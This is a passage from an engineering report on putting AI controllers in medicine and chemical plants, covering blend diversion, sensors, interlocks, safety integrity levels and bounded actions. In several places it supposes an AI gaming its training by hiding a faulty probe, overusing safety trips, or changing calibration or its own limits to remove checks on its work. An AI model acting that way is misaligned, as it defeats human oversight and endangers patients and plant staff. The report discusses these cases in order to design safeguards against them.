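1 − e^(−*t*/*τ*).

In Q13's example, the drug feeder runs 20% fast and the blend stays within 110% for up to 90 seconds. This fits a *τ* of about 130 seconds, because the output would then make half of the 20% change in 90 seconds and reach 110%.

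Now suppose that the AI wrongly stops the drug feeder for 60 seconds on the line that makes 100,000 tablets an hour. Without any mixing, about 1,700 tablets would contain no drug. In the tank model, the shortage spreads over many more tablets but is less severe in each. If the drug is a small part of the powder, so that the total flow hardly changes, the blend leaving the tank has these drug contents:

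| Seconds after the feeder stops | Drug content, % of label |
|---|---|
| 14 | 90 |
| 60 | 63 |
| 120 | 77 |
| 180 | 85 |
| 230 | 90 |
| 300 | 94 |

The blend is below 90% for about 216 seconds, long enough to make 6,000 tablets. A plant that diverts the full five minutes rejects about 8,300, which leaves a margin for error. If it diverted only the first minute's output, about 4,700 weak tablets would be mixed in with the good ones.

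On a line with a probe just ahead of the press, diversion then goes as follows:

1. The probe reads a drug content outside the limit.
2. Software uses the time of the reading and the residence time distribution to estimate which tablets contain affected powder.
3. The gate switches to waste before the first of those tablets arrives.
4. The reading returns to within the limits. The line waits for a further set time, so that the last affected tablets can pass, and the gate switches back.

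*Impact of Vertical Blender Unit Parameters on Subsequent Process Parameters* describes both the switch to waste and the delay before the return. The distance between probe and gate limits the time available to divert bad material. If material takes 20 seconds to travel between them, the reading, the calculation and the movement of the gate must all finish within 20 seconds. Each additional second lets about 28 bad tablets through. A feeder alarm can give earlier warning, because the hopper's weight stops falling before any change reaches the probe.

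The estimate can be no more accurate than the residence time distribution it uses. Engineers can measure this distribution by adding a tracer at the inlet and timing its arrival at the outlet. According to Q13, the tracer should flow like the ingredient it replaces and should not change how the powder sticks to surfaces. In *Process Design of Continuous Powder Blending Using Residence Time Distribution* (2020), Gyürkés, Madarász and colleagues used the drug itself, aspirin, as the tracer. In *Development and Use of a Residence Time Distribution (RTD) Model Control Strategy*, Hurley, Tantuccio and colleagues propose using such models to trace material through a line and remove what does not conform. An ISPE white paper explains that if an upset and the equipment's residence time are both known, so is the time the upset takes to clear.

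An AI can undermine that principle by changing the residence time. If it slows the line, powder usually stays in the blender longer, and a gate that still uses the old timing may close too early. The plant therefore needs residence times for the whole range of speeds the AI may use, and the software has to use the one that matches the current speed. The FDA's edition of Q13 recommends studying the process over its planned operating ranges and adding safety margins to the diverted amount because the estimates are uncertain.

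Diversion can also hide poor control. An AI that disturbs the feeder every hour may waste thousands of tablets a day while everything in the good container passes. Q13 asks manufacturers to investigate unexpected or frequent disturbances and, where the amount collected defines the batch, to consider how much material they diverted relative to what they kept. Eglovitch (2021), in *Pharmaceutical groups want more clarity on continuous manufacturing guideline*, reports one manufacturer's complaint that the draft dwelt too much on non-conforming material, which the manufacturer said had not been a significant issue. That is reassuring about continuous lines as manufacturers ran them in 2021, but it is weak evidence about a line whose settings an AI changes all day.

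### Measuring the blend and predicting it

A near-infrared probe measures light reflected from the powder blend, and a calibration model estimates the drug content from that measurement. The result is partly a prediction, but it is based on the blend itself. A process model can calculate the expected drug content from the feeder rates and the residence time distribution, without measuring the blend.

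A process model can warn of a bad blend before the powder reaches the probe, and it can cover periods when the probe is out of use. It also accounts for all the powder that the feeders deliver, whereas the probe measures only a small volume in front of its window. But the model's output depends on assumptions about the equipment, and the equipment can change without any change in the model's inputs.

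FDA's draft *Considerations for Complying With 21 CFR 211.110* (2025) gives an example of a model that misses a mixing fault. The model assumes that a mixer mixes uniformly, but powder clumps on the mixer's walls and the mixing becomes uneven. The feeders still deliver the right amounts, so the model's inputs don't change and it goes on predicting a uniform blend.

The regulation in the draft's title requires manufacturers to test in-process materials, as appropriate, for identity, strength, quality and purity, and their quality units to approve or reject the materials during production. The draft does not require manufacturers to remove physical samples, and on a continuous line it lets them assess the mixing at the press or after compression. It also says when small process adjustments need no new approval. But it concludes that a strategy relying solely on current process models would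 not satisfy the regulation. The FDA had seen no model for which the assumptions would stay valid in routine production and the manufacturer could detect it if they did not.

The FDA therefore wants manufacturers to pair a model with either in-process testing or process monitoring. Monitoring can include process inputs and outputs, and surrogate measurements where scientifically appropriate. For example, the temperature of the air leaving a dryer can stand in for the moisture of the powder.

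According to *Advanced manufacturing* (Eglovitch, 2025), the trade associations PhRMA and BIO, along with ISPE, objected that process models alone can be enough to predict batch uniformity. ISPE asked the FDA to remove or substantially revise the passage, fearing it would hold back new control methods well beyond continuous manufacturing. BIO wanted decisions based on science and risk instead of a categorical exclusion. PhRMA said the draft contradicted international guidance, under which models give "superior assurance of product quality".

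Pharmaceutical Technology's *Stakeholders React to FDA's Push for Quality, Integrity, and Uniformity* (2025) summarises individual companies' suggestions for showing that a model is still valid. Bristol Myers Squibb suggested a written plan for maintaining the model and verifying its assumptions, supported by a PAT method that measures tablets. Aspen Technology, which sells process software, said that statistical measures can detect when an assumption no longer holds and trigger a physical test.

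The FDA has the better argument about detection. Aspen's statistics can reveal a fault only if it changes something the plant records. Clumping might alter the power the mixer draws, for instance, but the statistics can't reflect that change unless an instrument records it. Bristol Myers Squibb's plan does include a measurement of the product, so it is close to what the FDA wants. The two differ mainly on how often to measure. If the plant measured tablets once an hour to check the model, it could make 100,000 between checks.

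PhRMA's appeal to international guidance is weaker than it sounds, at least against the current text. The FDA's 2026 questions and answers say that a combination of process controls and defined material properties may, in specific circumstances, give greater assurance than testing the end product. But the 211.110 draft asks for some check on the process or the material during production, and does not require end-product testing.

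Industry's objection to a blanket rule is fairer. A simple mixer with years of good data may need less checking than a new one, and PhRMA reasonably asked how to provide enough redundancy in testing without an excessive burden. The FDA leaves some room for this in the draft by objecting only to *current* models and inviting companies with alternatives to discuss them early. The draft does not mention AI, but an AI that predicts blend content from feeder signals would seem to be a process model in the FDA's sense. The two conditions may be harder for such an AI to meet, because its assumptions are seldom written down where staff can check them.

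The FDA has not finalised the guidance. Its page for the document labels it a draft and "Not for implementation", and its list *Newly added guidance documents*, which has entries for 2026 up to October 20, does not include a final version. Even a final version would only be a recommendation, but the regulation behind it is already binding. A manufacturer that relies on a model alone therefore still has to convince an inspector that it has tested or examined the material.

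### When the instrument is wrong

Pairing a model with a sensor helps only while the sensor works. Sensors drift as their parts age, and powder can build up on them. Q13 lists sensor fouling among the problems that may appear only when a plant extends its runs. If powder coats the probe's window, the probe keeps measuring that stuck layer while fresh powder goes past. The reading becomes unusually steady, which an operator could easily mistake for good control. An alarm for too little variation, as well as too much, would catch some of these cases.

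Cleaning or recalibrating the probe creates a gap in the data. In its edition of Q13, the FDA asks manufacturers to assess how such gaps could affect quality decisions, and to provide other checks where the risk calls for them. For an AI that controls the feeder, the simplest precaution is probably to hold the last good setting until readings resume.

A probe that works properly can also give wrong readings if its calibration does not cover the material being measured. Suppose the manufacturer calibrated it on blends containing 80% to 120% of the intended drug content, all made with filler from one supplier. Filler from another supplier may have larger particles that reflect light differently. The calibration model will still produce a number, which may look plausible. Software can compare each new spectrum with those in the calibration set and warn if it differs too much from them. This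 is a more promising use of the statistical measures Aspen recommends, because they work on a signal from the powder itself. The risk of wrong readings grows if the AI searches for better settings, since the search can take the process to conditions the calibration did not cover.

Readings also have to be frequent enough to catch faults. Because mixing spreads out the disturbance, the 60-second feeder stop puts the blend out of limits for 216 seconds, so a probe that reads once a minute will catch it at least three times. But a fault after the blender may last only a few seconds and fall between two readings.

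Averaging can hide a fault even when the probe has detected it. In the feeder example, the total shortfall is 60 seconds' worth of drug. That is at most a tenth of the drug due in any ten-minute period, so a ten-minute average never falls below 90% of target, although some tablets contain only 63%. Q13 therefore warns against averaging over a whole run and recommends that manufacturers choose intervals that suit the speed of the process.

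The worst arrangement is for the AI to control the process using the same sensor that is used to accept or reject the product. As with the probe that read 3% low, the AI's adjustments then hide the sensor's error. Suppose the error grows to 15%. With fixed feeder settings, a correct blend would read 85% and the gate would open, so the plant would waste good tablets but find the fault. With the AI in control, the true content would rise to about 118% (100/0.85) to keep the reading at 100%, so the gate would stay closed and the overdosed tablets would go into the good container. Real-time release testing based on that probe would pass them too.

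A manufacturer could make this worse by training the AI to minimise rejected material. Training would then favour any setting that gives a good reading, even if the reading is good only because of an error in the probe.

The remedy is a second source of evidence that does not depend on the probe. The drug feeder has to run about 18% fast to reach 118%, and the scale under its hopper shows this. Software can compare the amount of drug the feeder delivers with the amount the probe reports, and stop the line if they differ by more than a few per cent. The comparison does not work while the hopper refills. The scale can also drift, but the two instruments are unlikely to drift together. Laboratory tests of the tablets can catch errors that the comparison misses, but they take longer. The AI should not be able to change the probe's calibration, the gate's limits or the comparison rule, because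 any of these would let it remove the check on its own work.

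## Interlocks and separate safety systems

Plants have long kept the devices that protect people out of reach of the system that runs the process. The simplest is the interlock, which automatically blocks an action or forces a safe state when a set condition is met. It works the same way whether a bad command comes from an operator, a conventional controller or an AI.

### Doors and valves

A tablet press has fast-moving punches behind a guard door. A switch on the door lets power reach the motor only while the door is shut, so opening it cuts the power whatever speed the software has requested. Cutting the power may not be enough, because heavy equipment keeps turning for a while. PTQ (2025), a refining magazine, puts the typical rundown time of a motor drive at several seconds to minutes. If a press takes 20 seconds to stop and a person can reach the punches in two, the door also needs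 a lock that keeps it shut until the punches stop.

A valve interlock can act earlier, by blocking a dangerous action before it starts. Suppose a valve connects a pressurised reactor to a tank that can withstand only 3 bar, and a pressure switch holds the valve shut whenever the reactor is above 2.5 bar. If an AI sends the command to open at 5 bar, the valve stays shut. Blocking the action avoids having to interrupt it in time, so it is the better choice wherever engineers can specify the dangerous condition in advance.

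Each device responds to a single condition, whatever the reason for the command. This makes both easy to test, since staff can open the door or raise the pressure and see what happens. It also limits the hazards they can prevent. For example, if the pressure is low, the pressure switch will let the valve open into a tank that someone is cleaning.

### Sensor, logic and final element

For larger hazards, chemical plants install a safety instrumented system, a set of sensors, logic and valves or switches that is separate from normal control and brings the plant to a safe state. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publishes the two main standards. IEC 61508 covers electronic safety systems in any industry, and IEC 61511 adapts it to process plants. The first part of IEC 61511, *Functional safety* (2016), sets requirements from specification and design through operation and maintenance.

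Each hazard gets its own chain of devices, called a safety instrumented function. In a reactor that could burst from excess pressure, the chain might work as follows:

1. A pressure sensor measures the pressure in the vessel.
2. The logic solver, a small dedicated computer, compares the reading with a fixed limit, the trip point. Above the limit, it cuts the signal that holds the feed valve open.
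3. The feed valve, known as the final element, closes under the force of a spring. A power cut has the same effect, so losing power also makes the reactor safe.

*Determination of Alarm Safety Response Time* (Akintoye and Harrow, 2016) describes plant protection as a series of layers: normal control, then alarms and the operators who respond to them, then the safety instrumented system. Further layers, such as emergency response, limit the damage if an accident happens anyway. An AI that adjusts valves, like the program at Yokkaichi, belongs to the first layer.

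The layers' failure rates can be multiplied together only if the layers fail independently. Suppose operators miss one alarm in ten and the safety system fails once in 200 emergencies. If the two failures are unrelated, both happen once in 2,000 emergencies. But if both layers depend on one sensor, and that sensor is dead in one emergency out of 500, both fail in at least one emergency in 500.

Under *Human Response IPLs and Human Error Prevention IPLs (beyond administrative controls)* (Bridges, Dowell and Massello, 2026), an analyst may not assume that an operator who caused a problem will also correct it, because the cause of the error, such as fatigue or a faulty instruction, may still be present. The same concern applies to an AI that has misread the state of a reactor. A second copy of the model would be little better as a safeguard, since it would probably misread the same inputs.

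### A time budget for a reactor

Suppose the reactor bursts 120 seconds after the pressure passes the trip point. The sensor takes 10 seconds to register the change, the logic takes 1 second and the valve takes 15 seconds to close. The function needs 26 seconds, which leaves a margin of 94 seconds.

These figures are realistic. PTQ gives response times of 5 to 40 seconds for temperature sensors, though most pressure sensors respond faster. For shutdown valves, it gives half a second to two seconds per inch of valve size, so an eight-inch valve would take 4 to 16 seconds.

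Not all of the 94 seconds are spare, because the material already in the reactor keeps reacting after the feed stops. If the pressure would keep rising for another 40 seconds, the valve has to finish closing within 80 seconds of the trip point instead of 120.

Safety devices also slow down with age as valves stick and deposits build up on sensors. A common rule of thumb therefore allows a safety function only half of the available time, here 60 seconds. Dearden (2022), in *Specifying SIF Response Time*, calls this rule somewhat arbitrary and proposes estimating the slowing of each part separately. He suggests 7% a year, compounded, for parts exposed to fouling until the plant has its own data, and 0.5% for parts with no expected slowing, typically the logic.

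| Part | Seconds when new | Seconds after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor (7% a year) | 10 | 20 |
| Logic (0.5% a year) | 1 | 1 |
| Valve (7% a year) | 15 | 30 |
| Total | 26 | 51 |

The reactor still has enough time. Dearden's percentages are his own judgement, offered "for want of anything better", but the plant can use the method to decide what to measure. A test that confirms the valve closes should also time the closure.

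Dearden starts the clock at the trip point, but others start it at the original failure. If the 120 seconds ran from the failure and the pressure took 70 of them to reach the trip point, the function would have only 50 seconds to respond, which would be enough when it was new but not after ten years. Kenexis, an engineering consultancy, says on its podcast that the IEC 61511 committee is replacing the term "process safety time" with "maximum equipment response time" because people have used the old term so loosely.

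### Why the operator does not count here

The reactor would burst after two minutes, too soon for an operator who needs ten minutes to respond. The plant should still have an alarm, and a faster operator might occasionally respond in time, but the safety calculation cannot include either the alarm or the operator's response.

Counting an operator as a protection layer means claiming a specific reliability, normally that the operator's response fails no more than once in ten times. Bridges and colleagues want more than five minutes for a response entirely from the control room, and more than ten if someone has to go out into the plant. They accept the one-in-ten figure on expert judgement alone only if the operator has at least 15 minutes, has explicit instructions, acts alone and can see whether the action is working. Otherwise, the site has to support the figure with calculations or data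 from drills.

Other guidance is stricter. Akintoye and Harrow cite an industry guideline that recommends giving operators 20 to 30 minutes to respond to safety alarms. They simulated three faults on a xylene distillation column, including a blocked outlet and a loss of cooling. All three left less time than that, so alarms could not count as protection against any of them. In *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024), the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) expects nuclear sites to have automatic protection against faults that develop in less than about 30 minutes, though operators of simpler facilities can argue for a different limit.

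An earlier alarm would help only if the problem could be detected early enough. If the pressure rises steadily, an alarm that gives ten minutes' warning must be set five times as far below the bursting pressure as the trip point is. The reactor may normally run at that pressure, in which case the alarm would sound all day.

Bridges and colleagues stress that people, unlike a trip, can recognise a false alarm and avoid a needless shutdown. That makes them useful against slow faults. But if an analyst wrongly credited an operator with stopping the 120-second fault, the calculated accident rate would be ten times too low.

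### How often a safety function fails

A safety function spends most of its life waiting, so a failure can stay hidden until the next test or the next emergency. Engineers measure this with the average probability of failure on demand, where a demand is any occasion on which the function has to act. IEC 61508 groups these probabilities into four safety integrity levels (SIL). For functions that expect no more than one demand a year, the levels are:

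| Level | Average probability of failure on demand | Accidents prevented, out of those that would otherwise happen |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | at least 90% |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | at least 99% |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | at least 99.9% |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | at least 99.99% |

The probability depends on how often hidden failures occur and how long they stay hidden. Let *λ* be the rate of dangerous failures that nobody notices, and *T* the time between tests. At a time *t* after a successful test, the probability that the function has failed is about *λt*. It climbs from zero to *λT* and drops back to zero at the next test, if staff repair what they find. The average is half the maximum:

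PFDavg = *λT* / 2.

If the whole chain from sensor to valve has an undetected failure rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour and staff test it once a year (8,760 hours), its average probability of failure on demand is 10⁻⁶ × 8,760 / 2, or about 0.0044. That is about one failure in 230 demands, which is in the SIL 2 range. To qualify for SIL 2, the system must also meet the standards' requirements for how engineers design it and write its software.

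### An AI that needs rescuing more often

The accident rate is the demand rate multiplied by the probability of failure on demand. With one demand every ten years, the reactor's expected accident rate is 0.1 × 0.0044 = 0.00044 a year, or about one accident every 2,300 years.

Now suppose an AI takes over normal control and runs the reactor closer to its pressure limit because the yield is better there. The safety function then has to act once a year instead of once every ten years. The expected accident rate rises tenfold, to 0.0044 a year, or about one every 230 years, even though the safety system is unchanged and still meets SIL 2.

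The multiplication is an approximation that applies when demands are rare compared with tests, and at one demand a year it somewhat overstates the risk. Accidents also cannot be more frequent than the function's own hidden failures, however often the AI calls on the function. At a rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour, those failures occur about once in 114 years.

A plant can detect such a change early by counting trips. If the true rate is one every ten years, the probability of two or more in a given year is about 0.5%. Two trips in the AI's first year would therefore be a strong reason to suspect the AI, even though both ended safely. Recording them as proof that the protection works would be a mistake. If training penalises the AI for lost production but not for trips, the AI may learn to use the safety system as an ordinary way of stopping.

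The plant could restore the old accident rate by using a safety function that fails a tenth as often or by adding another independent layer of protection. Keeping the AI further from the limit is usually cheaper.

### Could an AI perform the safety function?

In the reactor example, the AI controls the process and a conventional system protects it. ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence* (2024), covers this arrangement and two others: AI inside the safety function, and AI as a tool for designing safety functions.

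There is a case for using AI inside the safety function. A trained model might recognise things that a fixed pressure limit cannot, such as a person in a camera image or a fault that shows up as an odd combination of individually normal readings.

It is hard to prove that a model will respond reliably enough in an emergency. Safety integrity level (SIL) 2 requires fewer than one failure per 100 demands. By the sampling formula used for sterility tests, a model would have to handle 299 independent emergencies without a failure to show this with 95% confidence, and about 3,000 for SIL 3. The plant would have to repeat the tests each time the model was retrained. A simulator can produce 3,000 emergencies overnight, but the plant would also have to show that they resemble real ones, which may occur only once in ten years.

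Makers of conventional safety software rely less on such statistics. They write down what the software must do and check that the code meets each requirement. A neural network has no line of code for a rule such as closing a valve at 10 bar, so this kind of review does not work on it.

The standards bodies deal with this by sorting AI technology into classes. Roughly, engineers can develop class I technology under existing safety standards, class II needs additional methods, and nobody has yet identified adequate methods for class III. The coming third edition of IEC 61508 uses these classes. According to a draft of its first part, BSI's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*, the standard will apply to class I, and to class II if developers also follow the successor to TR 5469. The drafts differ on class III, and this will have to be resolved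 in the final text. For class III, the draft of the first part covers only the hardware that runs it, whereas BSI's draft of the third part, on software, includes class III in its scope.

None of this is yet in force. TR 5469 offers guidance but no mandatory requirements, according to the certification company Nemko. Its successor, the technical specification TS 22440, will contain requirements. Those in part 1 cover risk factors, methods and system architectures for the same three uses, according to the German standards body DIN's entry, *Artificial intelligence*. Part 3, which gives examples, was still a committee draft when its comment period closed on April 11, 2026, according to ISO/IEC's entry. The IEC entry for the second part of IEC 61508 says voting closes on November 13, 2026, and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* lists the third edition as expected in early 2027.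 The 2010 edition applies until then.

A plant that wants the benefit sooner could let an AI start a shutdown but never prevent or cancel one. The AI would then add protection without the plant having to claim a particular level of reliability for it, but there would be more false shutdowns. ONR asks for the same asymmetry with human operators. They may start a safety system, but the design should keep them from negating a correct safety action.

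### Limits close to the hardware

Laboratories have begun to work out how such limits apply to agents based on language models. The Advanced Photon Source, near Chicago, is a ring-shaped accelerator that supplies intense X-rays to dozens of experimental stations called beamlines. *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (Du, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes how staff there let agents move samples, run scans and search old records. The paper treats an agent as a "fallible operator rather than as a safety controller".

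Du and colleagues recommend setting limits on travel, speed, exposure and command rate in the instrument's firmware (its built-in software) or control layer. If that is not possible, the limits go into ordinary program code between the agent and the instrument. A request outside the limits then fails before it reaches the hardware. An instruction in the agent's prompt does not count as a limit, because the model may misinterpret it or fail to follow it. The existing machine-protection systems still take precedence over the agent, and an operator can override it at any time.

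They consider a gateway between the agent's computer and the control system the most robust place for the boundary between reading and writing. The gateway lets the agent read selected signals and write only to the few channels its task requires. The restriction holds even if the agent writes its own script, because the script has to go through the same gateway.

One interlock at the beamlines comes from a queue server that has a single slot for operations that move equipment. While a scan occupies the slot, the server rejects any new command to move a motor, so an agent can't disturb the scan. Reading a motor's position doesn't need the slot and works at any time.

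Du and colleagues acknowledge that this interlock covers only commands that pass through the server, so it cannot detect a second program with direct access or an operator moving a motor by hand. The agent's link to the server also has no step for human approval. The software that runs the agent must provide that step, or the equipment moves without review.

The accelerator is a harder case, because its few million control channels don't divide naturally into separate instruments and every beamline depends on it. Most agent access is read-only. Where staff permit writing, software checks each command against a list of allowed channels and each channel's limit. The platform cannot yet arbitrate between two agents that try to change the same subsystem. So far the restrictions on writing have kept this from becoming a problem, but Du and colleagues expect to need arbitration as autonomy grows.

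The paper collects recommendations from people who run the facility. It gives no failure rates for the interlocks, so it cannot show that any of them would qualify for a safety integrity level. Its advice still suits a drug plant, where the equivalent would be to set a maximum speed in the feeder's own controller.

### How the protection fails

In 2005, a level sensor on a fuel tank failed at the Buncefield oil depot in England, so the operator got no high-level alarm. A separate safety switch should then have shut off the incoming fuel, but it failed too. The tank overflowed and the fuel exploded. Akintoye and Harrow use the accident to show why good design matters. It also shows that separate layers of protection don't help if both are out of order at the same time.

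Protection layers can also share parts in ways that are harder to spot. The UK's Health and Safety Laboratory (2016) lists questions that the usual layer analysis leaves out, such as whether an operator relies on the control system's sensor or closes a valve that another layer also uses. In either case the layers are not independent. An AI can make a shared sensor more dangerous. Suppose a pressure sensor reads 20% low and the AI raises the pressure until the reading is 8 bar. The true pressure is then 10 bar, and a trip set at 10 bar on the same sensor will not act until the true pressure reaches 12.5 bar.

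A second sensor helps less than the formula predicts, because some failures disable both sensors. Consider a reactor that either of two sensors can trip, each with the failure rate and yearly test used above. If the sensors failed independently, both would be out of action in about one demand out of 39,000. If 5% of failures hit both at once, for instance because the same deposit blocks them, this rises to about one in 4,100. The third edition of part 2 of IEC 61508 adds requirements on such common-cause failures.

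Staff may bypass a trip by switching it off to test or repair a sensor, and may forget to switch it on again. Bypassing a safety function for 24 hours a year adds 0.0027 to its average probability of failure, more than half of the original 0.0044, if emergencies are no less likely during the bypass. A bypass can also be a pipe around a valve. If someone leaves that pipe open, the feed keeps flowing even when the safety valve closes. It would be sensible for the plant to return an AI to fixed settings during any bypass, and the AI should have no means of starting one.

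Skipping tests reduces protection more slowly. By the same formula, a function left untested for ten years has an average probability of failure of about 0.044 over that period, so it drops from SIL 2 to SIL 1 without any visible change.

False trips often lead to the other problems, because operators who have lost several batches to a faulty sensor are tempted to bypass it. Requiring two sensors to agree reduces false trips, but then the failure of either one disables the function. Many plants therefore install three and act when any two agree. A shutdown can itself also be harmful. PTQ describes a refinery project where a loss of steam could have set off a cascade of further safety shutdowns. In another podcast episode, Kenexis describes a reactor where isolating the oxygen is better than tripping the whole unit. It also warns that hazard studies tend to overlook trips that are dangerous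 in combination.

When an AI controls a plant, the most serious weakness of interlocks is that they cover only the hazards engineers have specified. Engineers choose trip points by listing what can go wrong, and their lists reflect how people and conventional controllers run the plant. An AI may try combinations that nobody considered, such as opening two valves at the same time when each is safe to open alone. Engineers should therefore repeat the hazard study before giving an AI control and ask, for each command it can send, what would happen if that command came at the worst moment.

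Many errors in medicines manufacturing would not trip any interlock or safety system. If the drug feeder runs 20% fast, the tablets are too strong, but pressures and temperatures stay in their normal ranges and no machine is in danger. Safety standards mainly cover harm to people at the plant and to the environment around it. The BSI draft says only that manufacturers could also use IEC 61508 for systems that protect equipment or product. *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, guidance from the UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), classes product quality alarms as general alarms, except where GMP applies, as at a pharmaceutical plant.

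A drug maker can build quality interlocks with the same parts, such as an automatic stop when the feeder's scale and the near-infrared probe disagree. But an interlock like this needs a measurable sign of the error. If an AI has put the wrong strength into the master production record, the scale and the probe will agree and the press will keep running.

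## Limits on what the AI may do alone

A bounded action is one the AI may take alone because it falls within limits that people approved beforehand. Software stops or holds any other command. An interlock, by contrast, blocks only a few listed dangers. Bounding the AI's actions suits medicines manufacturing, where a wrong setting often trips no interlock. Fixed program code can enforce the limits, so they stay the same when the manufacturer retrains or replaces the model.

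### Four kinds of limit

The simplest kind of limit is an absolute range. On the tablet line, the plant might let an AI set the drug feeder anywhere between 95% and 105% of its target. A command to run 20% fast would never reach the feeder. The range also gives some protection against a bad sensor. When the near-infrared probe read 15% low, the AI overfed the drug, which hid the error. With the feeder capped at 105%, the probe would read about 89%, so the reject gate would open and the plant would find the fault.

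A range does not control how fast a setting moves. A glass-lined reactor may tolerate both 20°C and 120°C, yet its lining can crack if the temperature jumps from one to the other. A rate limit caps the change per step or per minute, which also gives the other checks time to work. If the process can safely move by a margin *M* and the AI can move it no faster than a rate *r*, then

time to harm ≥ *M* / *r*.

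A margin of 10°C and a limit of 1°C a minute give the other checks at least ten minutes. This holds only while the process follows its settings, so it does not apply to a runaway reaction.

Rate limits allow any number of small steps in the same direction. Suppose the plant allows a compression force of 10 to 20 kilonewtons, because powder lots differ, and 12 is right for today's lot. If the AI raises the force by 1% twenty times, it reaches 14.6 kilonewtons, an increase of about 22% (1.01²⁰ ≈ 1.22). Each step was small and the final value is in range, but the higher force makes harder tablets, which often dissolve more slowly. A cumulative limit caps the total change, for example at 5% from the last value that a laboratory result confirmed. Here it would block the fifth step, because 1.01⁵ is about 1.051.

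Another kind of cumulative limit applies to total exposure over time. For example, a cap on the surplus drug fed in any five-minute period could stop the series of short feeder spikes described in Q13 before the blend goes out of specification.

The last kind of limit covers combinations of adjustments. Suppose each 250-milligram tablet contains 5 milligrams of drug and 245 milligrams of filler. The AI may adjust each of the two feeders, one for drug and one for filler, by up to 5%.

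| Drug feeder, % of target | Filler feeder, % of target | Drug content, % of label |
|---|---|---|
| 105 | 100 | 104.9 |
| 100 | 95 | 105.2 |
| 105 | 95 | 110.3 |

Both settings in the last row are in range, but the blend is above the 110% limit. A limit on the ratio between the two feeders would prevent this.

### The design space

Drug makers already call a region of permitted combinations a "design space". ICH Q8, the international guideline on pharmaceutical development, defines it as the combinations of material properties and process settings that a manufacturer has shown to give acceptable quality. The manufacturer proposes the design space and regulators assess it. The manufacturer can then move within it without this counting as a change, but normally needs regulatory approval to move outside it.

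Under Q8, a set of ranges that the manufacturer tested one at a time is not a design space. In the feeder table, for example, the two ranges form a square, but one corner of that square is outside the acceptable region.

A design space is a good starting point for an AI's limits, but it usually specifies the allowed settings and not how they may change. If the manufacturer held the settings constant during each experiment, it has not shown that quality stays the same when they change every ten seconds. The manufacturer would also need to limit how fast the AI changes the settings and how much it changes them in total. It should keep the AI some distance inside the edge of the design space, because the edge's location and the instrument readings are both uncertain.

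### Adjusting without a new approval

The quality unit cannot sign off thousands of adjustments a day. In its draft guidance on 21 CFR 211.110, the FDA accepts that minor equipment and process adjustments typically need no additional approval from the quality unit if the manufacturer meets three conditions:

1. The adjustments are within limits that the manufacturer set beforehand and justified scientifically.
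2. The quality unit has approved those limits in the master production record and in the control strategy, which is the planned set of controls for the product.
3. The quality unit reviews the production data before it approves or rejects the batch.

The conditions divide the work between people and software. People justify and approve the limits before production starts. During production, software enforces them on each adjustment, fast enough to count as real-time control. The quality unit then reviews the results while it still holds the batch. Because the software has already blocked settings outside the limits, reviewers can concentrate on what the limits miss, such as a slow drift within the range.

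The third condition is easier to meet formally than to meet well. Nobody will read 8,640 adjustments a day, so the review has to rely on summaries. Useful summaries would include the total movement of each setting, the time it spent at a limit and the number of commands the software blocked. If the AI keeps a setting at its limit for half a shift, the cause is probably a faulty sensor, unusual material or a badly chosen limit.

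The draft gives no figure for "minor". It applies to finished medicines, including biological and animal drugs, but not to the manufacture of active ingredients, so it does not cover a reactor making the drug substance. The concession allows adjustments within the limits but not changes to the limits themselves. If an AI widened its own range, the quality unit would not have approved the range in use, and the second condition would not be met.

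### Cooling Google's data centres

Some of the most detailed public accounts of such limits come from cooling systems. In 2016, Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind built a program that recommended settings for cooling Google's data centres. Operators carried out the recommendations by hand but found this took too much effort. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes the next version, which applied the settings itself.

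Every five minutes, the AI read thousands of sensors and predicted how different combinations of settings would affect energy use. It discarded any action in which it had low confidence or that violated the operators' list of constraints. The local control system then checked the chosen action against its own constraints before carrying it out, so a fault in the remote software alone could not push the plant past the local limits. If the AI violated a constraint, the system automatically switched to a neutral state. Operators could also return to conventional rules at any time.

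Google restricted the AI to a narrower operating range than it might have used, accepting smaller savings. Even so, the improvement in cooling efficiency rose from 12% to about 30% over nine months. Gamble and Gao measured the improvement against past performance, so other changes at the sites may explain part of it. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) reports that critics faulted an earlier Google claim of a 40% cut in cooling energy for lacking peer review and reproducibility.

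There is also some doubt about whether Google's system used reinforcement learning, which means learning by trial and error which actions earn the highest score. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count it as confirmed reinforcement learning because there is no public primary source. A later paper from the same companies describes its own reinforcement-learning algorithm as similar to Google's, which partly answers the objection. The method matters little here, because the limits would work the same way on any controller.

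That later paper, *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (2022), gives better evidence. Luo, Paduraru and colleagues tested an AI on a university campus and on a building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. For three months, control alternated daily between the AI and each site's usual rules. After adjusting for weather and demand, energy use was 9% lower under the AI at one site and 13% lower at the other. The team had already tuned the usual rules, so the comparison was fairly demanding.

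The AI controlled twelve settings. It had to respect 59 limits on its actions and another 24 on the plant's response, such as water temperatures. The rules for running the plant included examples of every kind of limit:

- The chilled water setpoint had to stay between 40°F and 52°F, or about 4°C to 11°C.
- A chiller could not switch on and off more than once every two hours.
- The chillers had to share the running time in set proportions over several weeks.
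- The limit on one temperature depended on six other values.

Software could guarantee the limits on actions by never sending a forbidden one. The AI had to rely on predictions to meet the limits on the plant's response, such as the temperature limit in the last example. The team also kept some choices out of the model's control. Fixed rules set how many chillers ran, because the model looked only 15 minutes ahead, which was too short to account for a two-hour rule. The AI also had no control over the order in which the chillers started, which affects how they share the work over weeks.

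The AI used about 14 of its 288 daily decisions (5%) to try promising actions whose results it was unsure of. A building can tolerate five minutes of slight inefficiency, but a drug maker would probably have to confine such trials to material it does not intend to sell, or show that every point within the limits is acceptable.

### A chemical plant, and what has followed

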